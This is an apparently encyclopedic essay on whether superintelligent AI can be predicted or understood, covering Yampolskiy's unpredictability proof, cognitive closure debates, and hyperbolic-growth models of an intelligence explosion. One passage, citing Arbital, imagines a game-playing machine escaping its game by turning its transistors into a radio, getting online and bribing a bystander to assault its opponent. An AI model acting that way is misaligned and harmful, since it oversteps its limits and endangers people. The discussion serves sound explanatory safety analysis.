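A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 50% of the points. A player rated 200 points lower than the opponent expects about 24%, and one rated 400 points lower expects about 9%. At a gap of 800 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10²), or 1/101, so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games. The formula uses only the two ratings, which come from past results, so someone who does not know how the pieces move could apply it.

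The formula works less well for estimating a rating gap from results when one side always wins. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, says in its rating regulations that a score of zero or 100% leaves the rating difference indeterminate, and its table lists 800 points for such scores by convention. Someone who has lost every game to a program can therefore be confident of losing the next one without knowing how much stronger the program is. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), FIDE treats the favourite's expected score as 100% once the gap exceeds 735 points, so widening the gap further does not change the forecast.

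Vingean uncertainty is also much weaker between closely matched players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in their 1997 match. That score corresponds to an Elo difference of about 60 points, which six games are far too few to measure reliably. An ordinary club player could not have predicted Deep Blue's exact moves but could have been almost certain of losing. Kasparov could not predict its exact moves either, but he had beaten an earlier version in 1996 and had good reason to think he might win again.

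### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended the chess argument to superintelligence in general. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argued that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals.

His proof starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

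Even if the proof works, it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It would show that everyone will get at least one decision wrong, but not how many they will get wrong or whether the mistakes will matter. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance. He also suggests, as a simple heuristic, that an observer's surprise will be proportional to the difference in intelligence. Noughts and crosses is a counterexample, since a superintelligence could do very little there to surprise a competent adult. RandomBlue is another, because it would often surprise an observer who plays better than it does.

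More seriously, the proof assumes that anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is equally smart, however long those decisions take. Someone who needs 68,000 years to reproduce one of Deep Blue's moves makes the same decision, but hardly anyone would call that person an equally good chess player. A predictor with unlimited time could therefore predict a smarter system without being as smart, and the contradiction disappears. The proof needs the same limits on time and equipment as Vinge's Principle, but Yampolskiy does not state them.

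Yampolskiy later accepted part of this criticism. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence, and they mark it as not fully rigorous in their table of impossibility results. They add that the proof does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to be useful, and they ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be sufficient. For most practical purposes that question matters more than the theorem, and no proof of this kind can answer it.

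Yampolskiy also relates his claim to older limits in computer science. By Rice's theorem, no single method can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some processes do is to run them. Both limits apply even to programs that nobody would call intelligent, so they do not depend on one mind being smarter than another. They still allow some forecasts. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable if one follows only their large-scale pattern.

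He concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although people can still make AI safer. This does not follow from the proof alone. An unpredictable agent is still safe if all its available moves are harmless, as they are in chess. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that some of the agent's possible actions are dangerous and that nobody can rule them out in another way. This is plausible for an agent acting freely in the world, but it needs a separate argument.

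### What people can still predict

In Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city, but he does not need a map or even to know where in the city they started.

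One commenter under the essay found this unremarkable, since we can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine without predicting its path, and nobody thinks gravity is a genius. Another replied that the two predictions work differently. Someone who knows the chance that the ball will bounce left or right at every point can calculate where it will end up. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict the outcome of his game, as RandomBlue demonstrates, because the observer also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

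A third commenter compared the drive to a thermostat set to 20°C. People can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This comparison explains the drive better than it explains chess. A visitor with a map and a traffic report could predict many of the turns, so he mostly lacks information about the city. A chess player can see all the relevant information on the board and lacks only the ability to work out what follows from it.

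Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes an extreme case in *Vingean agency*. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He cannot predict her actions from her mistakes, because he does not think she makes any, so he can understand her only through her goals. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob should conclude that the cheese is probably on the left. If he later becomes able to calculate everything Alice will do, he no longer needs to think about her in terms of her goals. Demski, for example, understands how ants find food, but he can still treat them as simply finding it.

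A reply to Demski's post points out that the extreme case will be rare in practice, because the less capable party often has some information that the smarter one lacks. For example, a poor card player who has seen both hands can sometimes predict that a champion is about to lose a bet.

People may also predict some intermediate steps without knowing the final goal. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a giant, well-designed alien machine. They could work out that its hard metal pipes probably keep their shape for a reason and that its superconducting cables probably carry electricity efficiently. They wouldn't need to know what the electricity was for, because energy is useful for many purposes. Writers on artificial intelligence call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things along the way.

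People disagree about how far such predictions reach. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* suggests that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals advanced AI is likely to have. Even where it holds, people can predict few details from it. They might expect a superintelligence to gather energy, but not know how it would do so or how much it would want.

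Yampolskiy quotes two writers who apply this kind of reasoning to the world after the singularity. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought it would be powerful enough to make the world fit its values, so people could predict the broad outcome if they knew those values. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics let people rule out some possibilities. Nielsen's claim is safer, although it depends on people having the laws right. Bostrom's expanding sphere assumes a superintelligence that keeps wanting more resources, and one that was content with a single planet would not spread this way.

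### When the goal is unknown

A visitor who knows that the driver is skilled, but not where the driver wants to go, can be confident that they will arrive somewhere the driver chose but cannot say where. Greater skill makes the destination harder to predict, because a very good driver will not be stopped by the wrong turns and closed roads that might have stopped a bad one.

Observers can try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. If a stranger keeps checkmating opponents, the stranger is probably trying to win. This inference assumes that the stranger is competent, because a terrible player trying to win and an excellent player trying to lose could make the same losing moves. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that, in general, behaviour alone is not enough to separate what an agent wants from how it plans, even if observers prefer the simplest explanation. Observers need further assumptions,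 and it is hard to know which ones are safe for an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Knowing the goal may not be enough either. In chess, predicting the winner covers nearly everything most players care about. In the wider world, an agent can reach the same goal in many ways, with very different side effects. Yampolskiy thinks that most paths to any desirable state of the world would be undesirable and unsafe. He does not prove this, and it is unclear how one would count the paths. But someone who was certain that a superintelligence would cure a disease could still be badly wrong about what else would happen as a result.

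Side effects are especially hard to predict when nobody can list the agent's options. In chess, both players can list the legal moves, and there are only twenty at the start. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might try, but it is easily containable in the wider world because the novice knows it will not knock over the board.

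The same Arbital article warns that a machine playing a game may be able to act outside it. A machine that plays noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful adult within the rules, but it might use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but it shows that the exception for simple games assumes the machine can act only within the game. A program less capable than people could also be uncontainable if it searched among possibilities that people rarely consider, and Yudkowsky thinks that most stories about programs doing surprising things fit this description.

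He describes a stronger kind of uncontainability, in which the agent relies on facts that the observer does not know. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. They could not have predicted the design of an air conditioner, or recognised a sketch of one as a solution without a demonstration or an explanation, because they did not know the physics that makes it work. They could presumably have learned that physics from a patient teacher.

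## Could there be ideas that no human can understand?

A teacher might explain an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, but not to a goldfish. Some ideas may be as far beyond people as thermodynamics is beyond a goldfish, and no amount of teaching would help. Possibly, though, people could learn any idea given enough time, in which case a superintelligence that was willing to explain itself could close the gap Vinge described. Otherwise, even its most honest explanations would fail.

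### Goldfish and insects

In September 1998, members of the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology, spent two weeks arguing about Vinge's essay. Vinge wrote in the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or, he joked, a goldfish. He thought people's innate mental flexibility had been enough to cope with earlier changes in technology, but that this one would be different in kind.

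His comparison amounts to a short argument:

1. A goldfish cannot understand people, however long it watches them.
2. A superintelligence would exceed people by about as much as people exceed goldfish.
3. Therefore people could not understand a superintelligence, however long they watched it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that year that the conclusion does not follow, because it rests on the assumption that minds stand on a ladder and none can understand anything much higher up. Hanson thought the sciences of language, logic and computation instead suggest a sharp division between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and restricted ones, which cannot. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, so the same limit need not apply to them. Hanson allowed that understanding the most capable future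 minds might require concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

This reply answers the goldfish comparison better than the chimpanzee comparison. Chimpanzees can learn to use symbols for objects and small numbers, so they have some capacity for abstraction, yet none has learned any physics. Human abstraction might be incomplete in a similar way. Hanson would presumably answer that chimpanzees lack a general language and that this is what matters. That is plausible, but it assumes that there is only one such threshold and that people have already passed it.

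Vinge's own examples give Hanson some support. In 1993, Vinge tried to convey how strange strongly superhuman minds would be by asking what happens when pieces of a self can be copied and merged, or when self-awareness can grow and shrink to suit a problem. Readers can understand these questions even if they can't imagine living like that. In the 1998 debate, Vinge also said more mildly that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which leaves room for people to understand some of it.

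People on the list sometimes made a similar comparison with insects, saying that a superhuman mind would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and that trying to understand one was therefore hopeless. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything, so their failure to understand people in particular shows very little. To make the comparison fair, he considered something insects do have, a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its instincts must contain some information about where food and danger are. One can then ask whether this model works as well for people as for everything else the butterfly meets.

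Finney thought that simple animals can predict people's behaviour fairly well. Butterflies fly away from people as they do from other large animals, which is useful because some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches predict enough about people to live off them. By analogy, people might correctly predict the aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour that human concepts can describe, even if most of its thoughts were far beyond human understanding.

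But Finney's examples are all insects that did well. The Rocky Mountain locust formed enormous swarms over the American plains in the 1870s, and nobody has collected a live one since 1902. Farmers probably wiped it out by ploughing and irrigating the valleys where it laid its eggs. The locust's instincts could cope with birds and bad weather but not with ploughs. Natural selection also shaped insects' instincts over a huge number of generations by killing those that reacted wrongly. People facing a superintelligence would not have that many attempts. Finney's analysis shows that a limited mind can predict some of what a greater one does, but it may miss what matters most.

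### Arguments for permanent limits

Comparisons with animals do not say what would stop a person from understanding an idea. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), gave an account of this with his notion of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. His general argument runs roughly as follows:

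1. Minds are biological products, and each kind has its own powers and blind spots. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot.
2. Whether something exists does not depend on who can grasp it. Electrons exist, although monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of one.
3. Nothing guarantees that human ways of forming concepts reach everything that exists.
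4. Therefore there may be true theories that no human could understand.

McGinn illustrates this with an imagined mind that works the way the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea copied from something perceived. Such a mind could never think about atoms, because it could never perceive one. It could still notice that water freezes and wonder why, so it would find the physical world permanently baffling, even though water would freeze for the same reasons we already understand.

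So far, McGinn has concluded only that closure is possible. To show that people are actually closed to something, he turned to consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and that people will never grasp this property because neither introspection nor studying the brain can reveal it. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals cells and signals arranged in space, and McGinn argues that theories built to explain such observations will never need to mention experience. This is an argument by elimination, so it fails if there is a third way of forming concepts that he has not considered. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

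McGinn drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in the 1970s divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In Chomsky's favourite illustration, rats can learn many mazes, but not one where the correct rule is to turn at every prime number, because a rat has no concept of a prime. What counts as a mystery therefore depends on the species. Chomsky thought there must be mysteries for humans too, because the structure that makes a capacity powerful also limits it, just as the genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings.

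Computers are a counterexample to the general rule that anything with a definite structure has a limited range. A laptop has a fixed design, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory, including programs nobody had thought of when it was built. Chomsky may still be right about people, but he would need to show that the human mind is less flexible than a laptop in this respect.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. In representational closure, people cannot produce a true theory of something, while in psychological closure they have the true theory but cannot grasp it intuitively. McGinn claims the first, but his evidence is that the mind-body problem baffles us, which at most supports the second. Quantum mechanics shows that the second can occur without the first. Physicists can state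 the theory exactly and use it to calculate results to many decimal places, yet many of them say they cannot make intuitive sense of it. People might be in the same position with much of what a superintelligence told them.

Vlerick and Boudry also exclude some kinds of ignorance from cognitive closure. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but that is because of where we are, and any other mind here would have the same problem. Truths that people will never learn because they lack the time, interest or resources do not count either. Closure is therefore a strong claim, and a superintelligence could get so far ahead that people would never catch up, even if they were capable of understanding every idea it had.

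Another objection comes from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who argued that anyone who understands a problem must be able, in principle, to understand something that would solve it. On this view, understanding a question already involves knowing what an answer would look like. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against Kriegel, and the dispute remains open. Kriegel's principle seems too strong, because a five-year-old can sincerely ask why the sky is blue without any idea of what an explanation in terms of light waves would look like. But the child will usually be able to understand the explanation later, and Kriegel could say that his principle requires only this.

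In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert (2022) considers the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot answer questions about physics or even have the idea of a question. He asks whether understanding reality might require something as basic as questions and answers, but as far beyond us as questions are beyond the paramecium. If so, we would not experience it as a mystery, because we would not notice that anything was missing. The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor, summarises his essay with the example of a dog that probably cannot understand that someone made its food can from processed rocks.

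Wolpert also notes that all human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols, just as human language does. It may be a lucky coincidence that reality fits this form, or people may notice only the parts of reality that do.

Almost all real numbers, which are the numbers with possibly endless decimals, cannot be described by any finite string in a given language. One can list all the finite strings of an alphabet, shortest first and then alphabetically, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the real numbers. People proved this using finite strings, so a mind can sometimes discover a limit of its own language. A superintelligence that also thought in finite strings would be unable to name most of these numbers.

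Evolution seems to support Wolpert's view. Every earlier species failed to grasp most of what there is to know, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species to wonder about this could grasp all of it. This argument is persuasive if understanding increases gradually. But if there is a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything, the first species to cross it would probably also be the first to wonder about its own limits, and there would be no coincidence.

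### Arguments for universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, defends a threshold of this kind in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle create and understand any explanation that any mind can. Deutsch compares this universality with that of numeral systems. Tally marks become unusable for large numbers, and a system with a separate letter for each large value eventually runs out of letters, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can express every whole number. A fairly small change in the rules turns a limited system into an unlimited one, and Deutsch thinks something similar happened to the human mind.

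Deutsch considers two ways in which an alien or a machine might understand something that people could not. It might have more speed or memory, but people can add to their own with computers and notebooks. Or it might have a kind of understanding that no such aid could provide. Deutsch rejects the second as equivalent to believing in the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world has no explanation. This is unfair to McGinn, who holds that consciousness has a natural explanation which human minds cannot reach. To answer him, Deutsch needs the further claim that a human mind can hold any explanation that another physical mind can.

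In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, accepts that superintelligence might eventually arrive, though he expected it to take centuries or longer. But he finds it hard to believe that it would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs or snails. Similarly, computer scientists have good reason to think that no kind of computer would be as far beyond today's as today's are beyond the simplest machines.

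The simplest machines Aaronson considers are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A finite automaton with a hundred states cannot reliably check whether the brackets in a formula match, because once a hundred brackets are open it has no state left for the next one. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape to write on, so it can check any formula. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single Turing machine can imitate any other if it has a description of that machine. Nobody has found a physically plausible computer that can solve a problem this universal machine cannot, so Aaronson writes that "There is a ceiling to computational expressive power." Above a certain threshold, machines differ in speed and memory but not in what they can eventually compute.

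The argument from this to human understanding has four premises:

1. Every thought a superintelligence has is a computation that a universal machine could carry out.
2. A person with enough paper and time can do whatever a universal machine can do.
3. Therefore a person could carry out every thought that a superintelligence has.
4. Anyone who can carry out a thought step by step can understand it.

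It would follow that people can understand anything a superintelligence can. The first premise is a reasonable guess about physics, but the fourth is much more doubtful. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks no Chinese but follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers persuade people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, though he has no idea what any of it means. Many defenders of artificial intelligence reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even though the man does not. But anyone who gives this reply should also accept that a person who works through a superintelligence's thoughts on paper might not understand them, even if the whole system does.

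The fourth premise also proves too much. The rules of a universal machine can be very simple, so a trainer might teach a dog to carry them out by moving coloured tokens, if the dog lived long enough. The premise would then imply that the dog could understand calculus. Defenders of universality want to include people and exclude dogs, so they need to explain understanding as more than executing steps. The capacity for abstraction that Hanson describes is a natural candidate, but nobody has proved that abstraction has an upper limit, as computation does.

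Aaronson accepts that following a superintelligence might take a very long time. If it thought ten thousand times faster than we do, he says, we could understand history only by "playing it in extreme slow motion". A person would need about 27 years to replay one day of its thinking.

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that even when we know something can be computed, how efficiently it can be computed matters philosophically. Suppose one method takes *n*² steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and another takes 2ⁿ. At one step a second, a problem of size 100 takes the first method less than three hours and the second about 4 × 10²² years, though both work in principle. We therefore learn very little from the claim that people could understand a superintelligence in principle unless we are also told how long it would take.

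### Concepts that nobody could translate

So far, both sides have assumed that it makes sense to talk about ideas we could never express. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted this in his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". A conceptual scheme is a way of dividing up the world into kinds of thing, and Davidson assumed that creatures with a scheme very different from ours would have a language we could not translate. His argument can be put in four steps:

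1. To count as having concepts at all, the creatures must hold beliefs that are largely true.
2. Our best account of truth explains what it is for a sentence to be true by giving its meaning in a language we understand. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
3. We therefore cannot make sense of sentences that are true but that we could never translate.
4. Therefore we cannot make sense of a conceptual scheme that is entirely beyond us.

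Davidson also rejected the idea of conceptual schemes that are only partly beyond us. We can work out what someone's words mean only if we assume that they agree with us about most things. If some of their sentences then seem bizarre, we cannot tell whether they have different concepts or just different opinions.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. Nagel asks us to imagine people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They can talk, and they know a lot about the world, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them suggested that some truths were beyond their whole species, that person would be right, and anyone who used Davidson's argument to show that the suggestion made no sense would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason why we could not be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind. We can think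 about what we cannot conceive by using very general ideas such as "something" and "everything", without any more specific concept of it. McGinn cites the book in support of the view that some properties may be forever beyond our grasp.

A follower of Davidson could answer that the nine-year-olds share most of our language. They know what light, clocks and falling objects are, and could understand a good deal of what we told them about relativity, so Nagel's example does not describe a scheme that is *wholly* beyond them. This answer saves the first part of Davidson's argument but makes it less relevant. A superintelligence that people built and trained on human writing would presumably share many of our concepts and could translate everything we say, but it might also have further concepts that it could not explain to us. Nagel's example shows that this possibility makes sense, though not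 that any such concepts exist.

### A proof of a billion lines

Suppose a machine writes a mathematical proof one billion lines long. Each line is easy to check and takes a reader ten seconds. The whole proof would take about 317 years without sleep, so no human will ever read all of it. By Vlerick and Boudry's standard, humans are still not cognitively closed to this proof, because only time prevents them from reading it.

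About 950 people could share the work of checking the proof and finish in a year if each read for eight hours every day. If they found no errors, everyone would have good reason to believe the theorem. But "understanding a proof" can mean at least three things, and the readers would have achieved only part of one of them.

The first is following each step, which this team could do only together. The second is holding the whole proof in mind well enough to see why the theorem is true. Sometimes people can do this without reading every line, because a good summary can replace a million lines with one general result that they can remember and use. The third is coming up with the idea oneself. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check this by hand in an hour or so, but by one account Cole said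 that finding it had taken him "three years of Sundays".

The second kind of understanding may sometimes be impossible for any mind. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They showed that every whole number up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. At a hundred bytes a line and ten seconds a line, reading it would take more than 600,000 years. People understand the question, the answer and the method, which was to rule out a huge number of cases, but nobody can say why the colouring first fails at 7,825. There may be a short explanation that a better mind would see, or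 there may be nothing to understand beyond the cases themselves.

Some theorems have no short proof from a given set of axioms. Whatever limit on proof length one calculates from the length of a statement, some provable statements have only longer proofs. If a calculated limit always held, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length, but Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement. Adding new axioms can make some proofs much shorter, as Kurt Gödel pointed out in the same year, so finding better concepts does help. But no fixed set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic makes every provable statement easy to prove.

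These results limit a superintelligence too. It could read a billion lines faster than people can, but however much time and memory it had, some proofs would be too long for it. Universality is compatible with this because it means only that people can follow steps of this kind, not that a person could understand their point within a lifetime.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

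How much universality would help depends on what makes a mind superior. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. Speed superintelligence is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence is close to what he called strong superhumanity.

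As with weak superhumanity, people could follow any single thought of a speed superintelligence but could not keep up. This would be true even if Deutsch were wrong about universality. People would have to rely on samples and summaries, as a manager does with a large staff, and would need some reason to trust the summaries.

Collective superintelligence is already partly familiar. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan mentioned the claim that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that companies were already superintelligences of a kind, able to make things too complex for individual minds to grasp. Hanson was more optimistic, writing that individuals can handle only so much complexity but humanity as a whole has no such limit, because groups understand things that none of their members do. He is right that each part of an airliner has engineers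 who understand it, but problems often come from the way the parts interact, and there may be nobody who understands the interaction. If every member of a collective superintelligence thought as people do, people could follow each contribution and still be unable to hold the whole in mind.

Of the three kinds, universality makes a decisive difference only for quality superintelligence. Bostrom thought that adding more minds, or faster ones, cannot always make up for a lack of quality. His example was that an office building full of literary hacks might never produce anything as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote largely alone. But this example is about having ideas rather than understanding them, since many people who could never have written Proust's novel can read it with insight. If Deutsch is right, every quality superintelligence would likewise have ideas that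 people would never have had but could learn afterwards, unless learning them took too long. If McGinn is right, people might be unable to understand some of its ideas, just as a rat cannot understand prime numbers.

Nobody has found a test that would decide between permanent limits on human understanding and universality, the view that people can understand any idea. Believers in permanent limits can't give an example of an idea that no human can understand, because explaining it would show that a human understood it. Those who believe in universality can point to everything people have learned so far, but that includes only ideas people were able to learn. The best evidence would come from a superintelligence that seriously tried to teach people what it knew. Universality would look more likely if it succeeded every time. If it repeatedly failed to teach the same idea, people would still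 have to work out whether they could never understand it or just needed much longer, perhaps a few hundred years.

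## Does anything in an intelligence explosion really go to infinity?

How far a superintelligence could get ahead of people depends on how fast it improves and whether that improvement has a limit. Yudkowsky wrote in a November 1996 mailing-list post that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Some growth formulas do reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. But nobody has ever measured an infinite amount of anything, so such a formula must stop describing the world before that date.

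### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a sensible value. A simple example is 1/*x*, which equals 10 when *x* is 0.1 and 1,000 when *x* is 0.001, and grows without limit as *x* shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity *x* grows exponentially if its rate of growth is proportional to its size:

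d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*

Here d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which *x* changes and *k* is a constant. Money in an account with a fixed interest rate grows like this, and each doubling takes the same time. A quantity that doubles every year grows about 10³⁰-fold in a century, but the formula still gives a finite number for every date.

Growth is hyperbolic if the rate rises faster than the size:

d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*^(1+*e*)

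The number *e* can be anything above zero. If *e* is 1, a quantity that becomes twice as large grows four times as fast. Starting from a value of *x*₀, it becomes infinite at time

*T* = *x*₀^(−*e*) / (*e*·*k*)

We can derive this date by adding up the time each small increase takes. An increase of d*x* takes a time of d*x* divided by the growth rate, and *T* is the total of these times from *x*₀ to infinity. The total is finite for hyperbolic growth, because the later increases take so little time, but infinite for exponential growth.

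A simple example is *x* = 1/(1 − *t*/100), with *t* in years. It follows the hyperbolic equation with *e* = 1, *k* = 0.01 and *x*₀ = 1, so *T* is 100 years. The table compares it with an exponential that starts at the same size and with the same growth rate, 1% a year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
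| 100 | 2.72 | undefined |
| 101 | 2.75 | −100 |

The two columns are so similar for the first fifty years that someone with rough measurements might be unable to tell them apart. After that, the hyperbolic quantity doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, and so on. After year 100 the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless if *x* is a population or an amount of computing power.

The singularity can also be far in the future. With the same *k* and *x*₀ but an *e* of 0.01, *T* is 10,000 years. By year 5,000, *x* has grown about 10³⁰-fold, so almost any real quantity would have reached some limit long before the formula's value became infinite.

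### The population formula that ended in 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a hyperbolic formula for world population. They reasoned that crowding slows growth in most species because the animals compete for food, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their equation as d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1+*k*), where *N* is the population and the best value of *k* is about 1. Here *k* has the same role as *e* in the equation above.

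Von Foerster's team fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The formula becomes infinite in November 2026, give or take five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the team chose Friday the 13th as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

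That Friday has now passed. The table compares the formula with United Nations figures from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), in billions of people at mid-year.

| Year | Formula | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 (projected) |

One day before its final date, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, each with less than 2.5 square metres of land.

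The formula worked well for about thirty years after its publication. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby could still title a follow-up paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The total fell behind the formula only in about 1994, but the growth rate had fallen behind in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years earlier. According to Statistics Times, the real rate peaked at 2.28% a year in 1963, when the formula required only 1.6%. The real rate then fell, while the rate required by the formula kept rising, to more than 15% by 2020. Checking whether the doubling time is still shrinking is therefore a better test of hyperbolic growth than checking the total, which can keep up with the formula for years after the pattern has ended.

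The formula also fails for the distant past. It implies that there was just one human about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, but the 1960 paper also proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some such limit to stop the growth in time. On this reading, something had to change by the doomsday date, but the equation could not show what.

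Hanson instead described the same acceleration in economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth with sudden jumps in the growth rate between them. In his estimates, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Plotted over a long enough span, these periods could look like a single hyperbola. Hanson thought superhuman machines might bring another jump, to doublings every month or even every week. Such growth would transform the world, but the economy would still be finite at every point in time.

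### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, applied hyperbolic growth to machines that do research. He assumed that human computer scientists were doubling computing power per dollar every four years, and asked what would happen once machines joined them.

He let *c* stand for the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Computing power per dollar is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* measures yearly spending on artificial researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community. He then wrote two equations:

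d*c*/d*t* = *R*·*x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A*·*c*

The first means that the same money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that twice as many researchers make computing get cheaper twice as fast. Setting *A* to 0.1733 gives one doubling every four years when *c* is 1. Together the two equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

When *c* is large, the *c*² term outweighs the others and the growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff supposed that machines equal to the whole community would eventually cost 100 million dollars, and that people would spend 10 million dollars a year on more of them, so *R* is 0.1. The community then becomes infinite after about eleven years. Spending ten times as much brings this "infinity point" forward to under five years, and spending a tenth as much delays it to about twenty-one.

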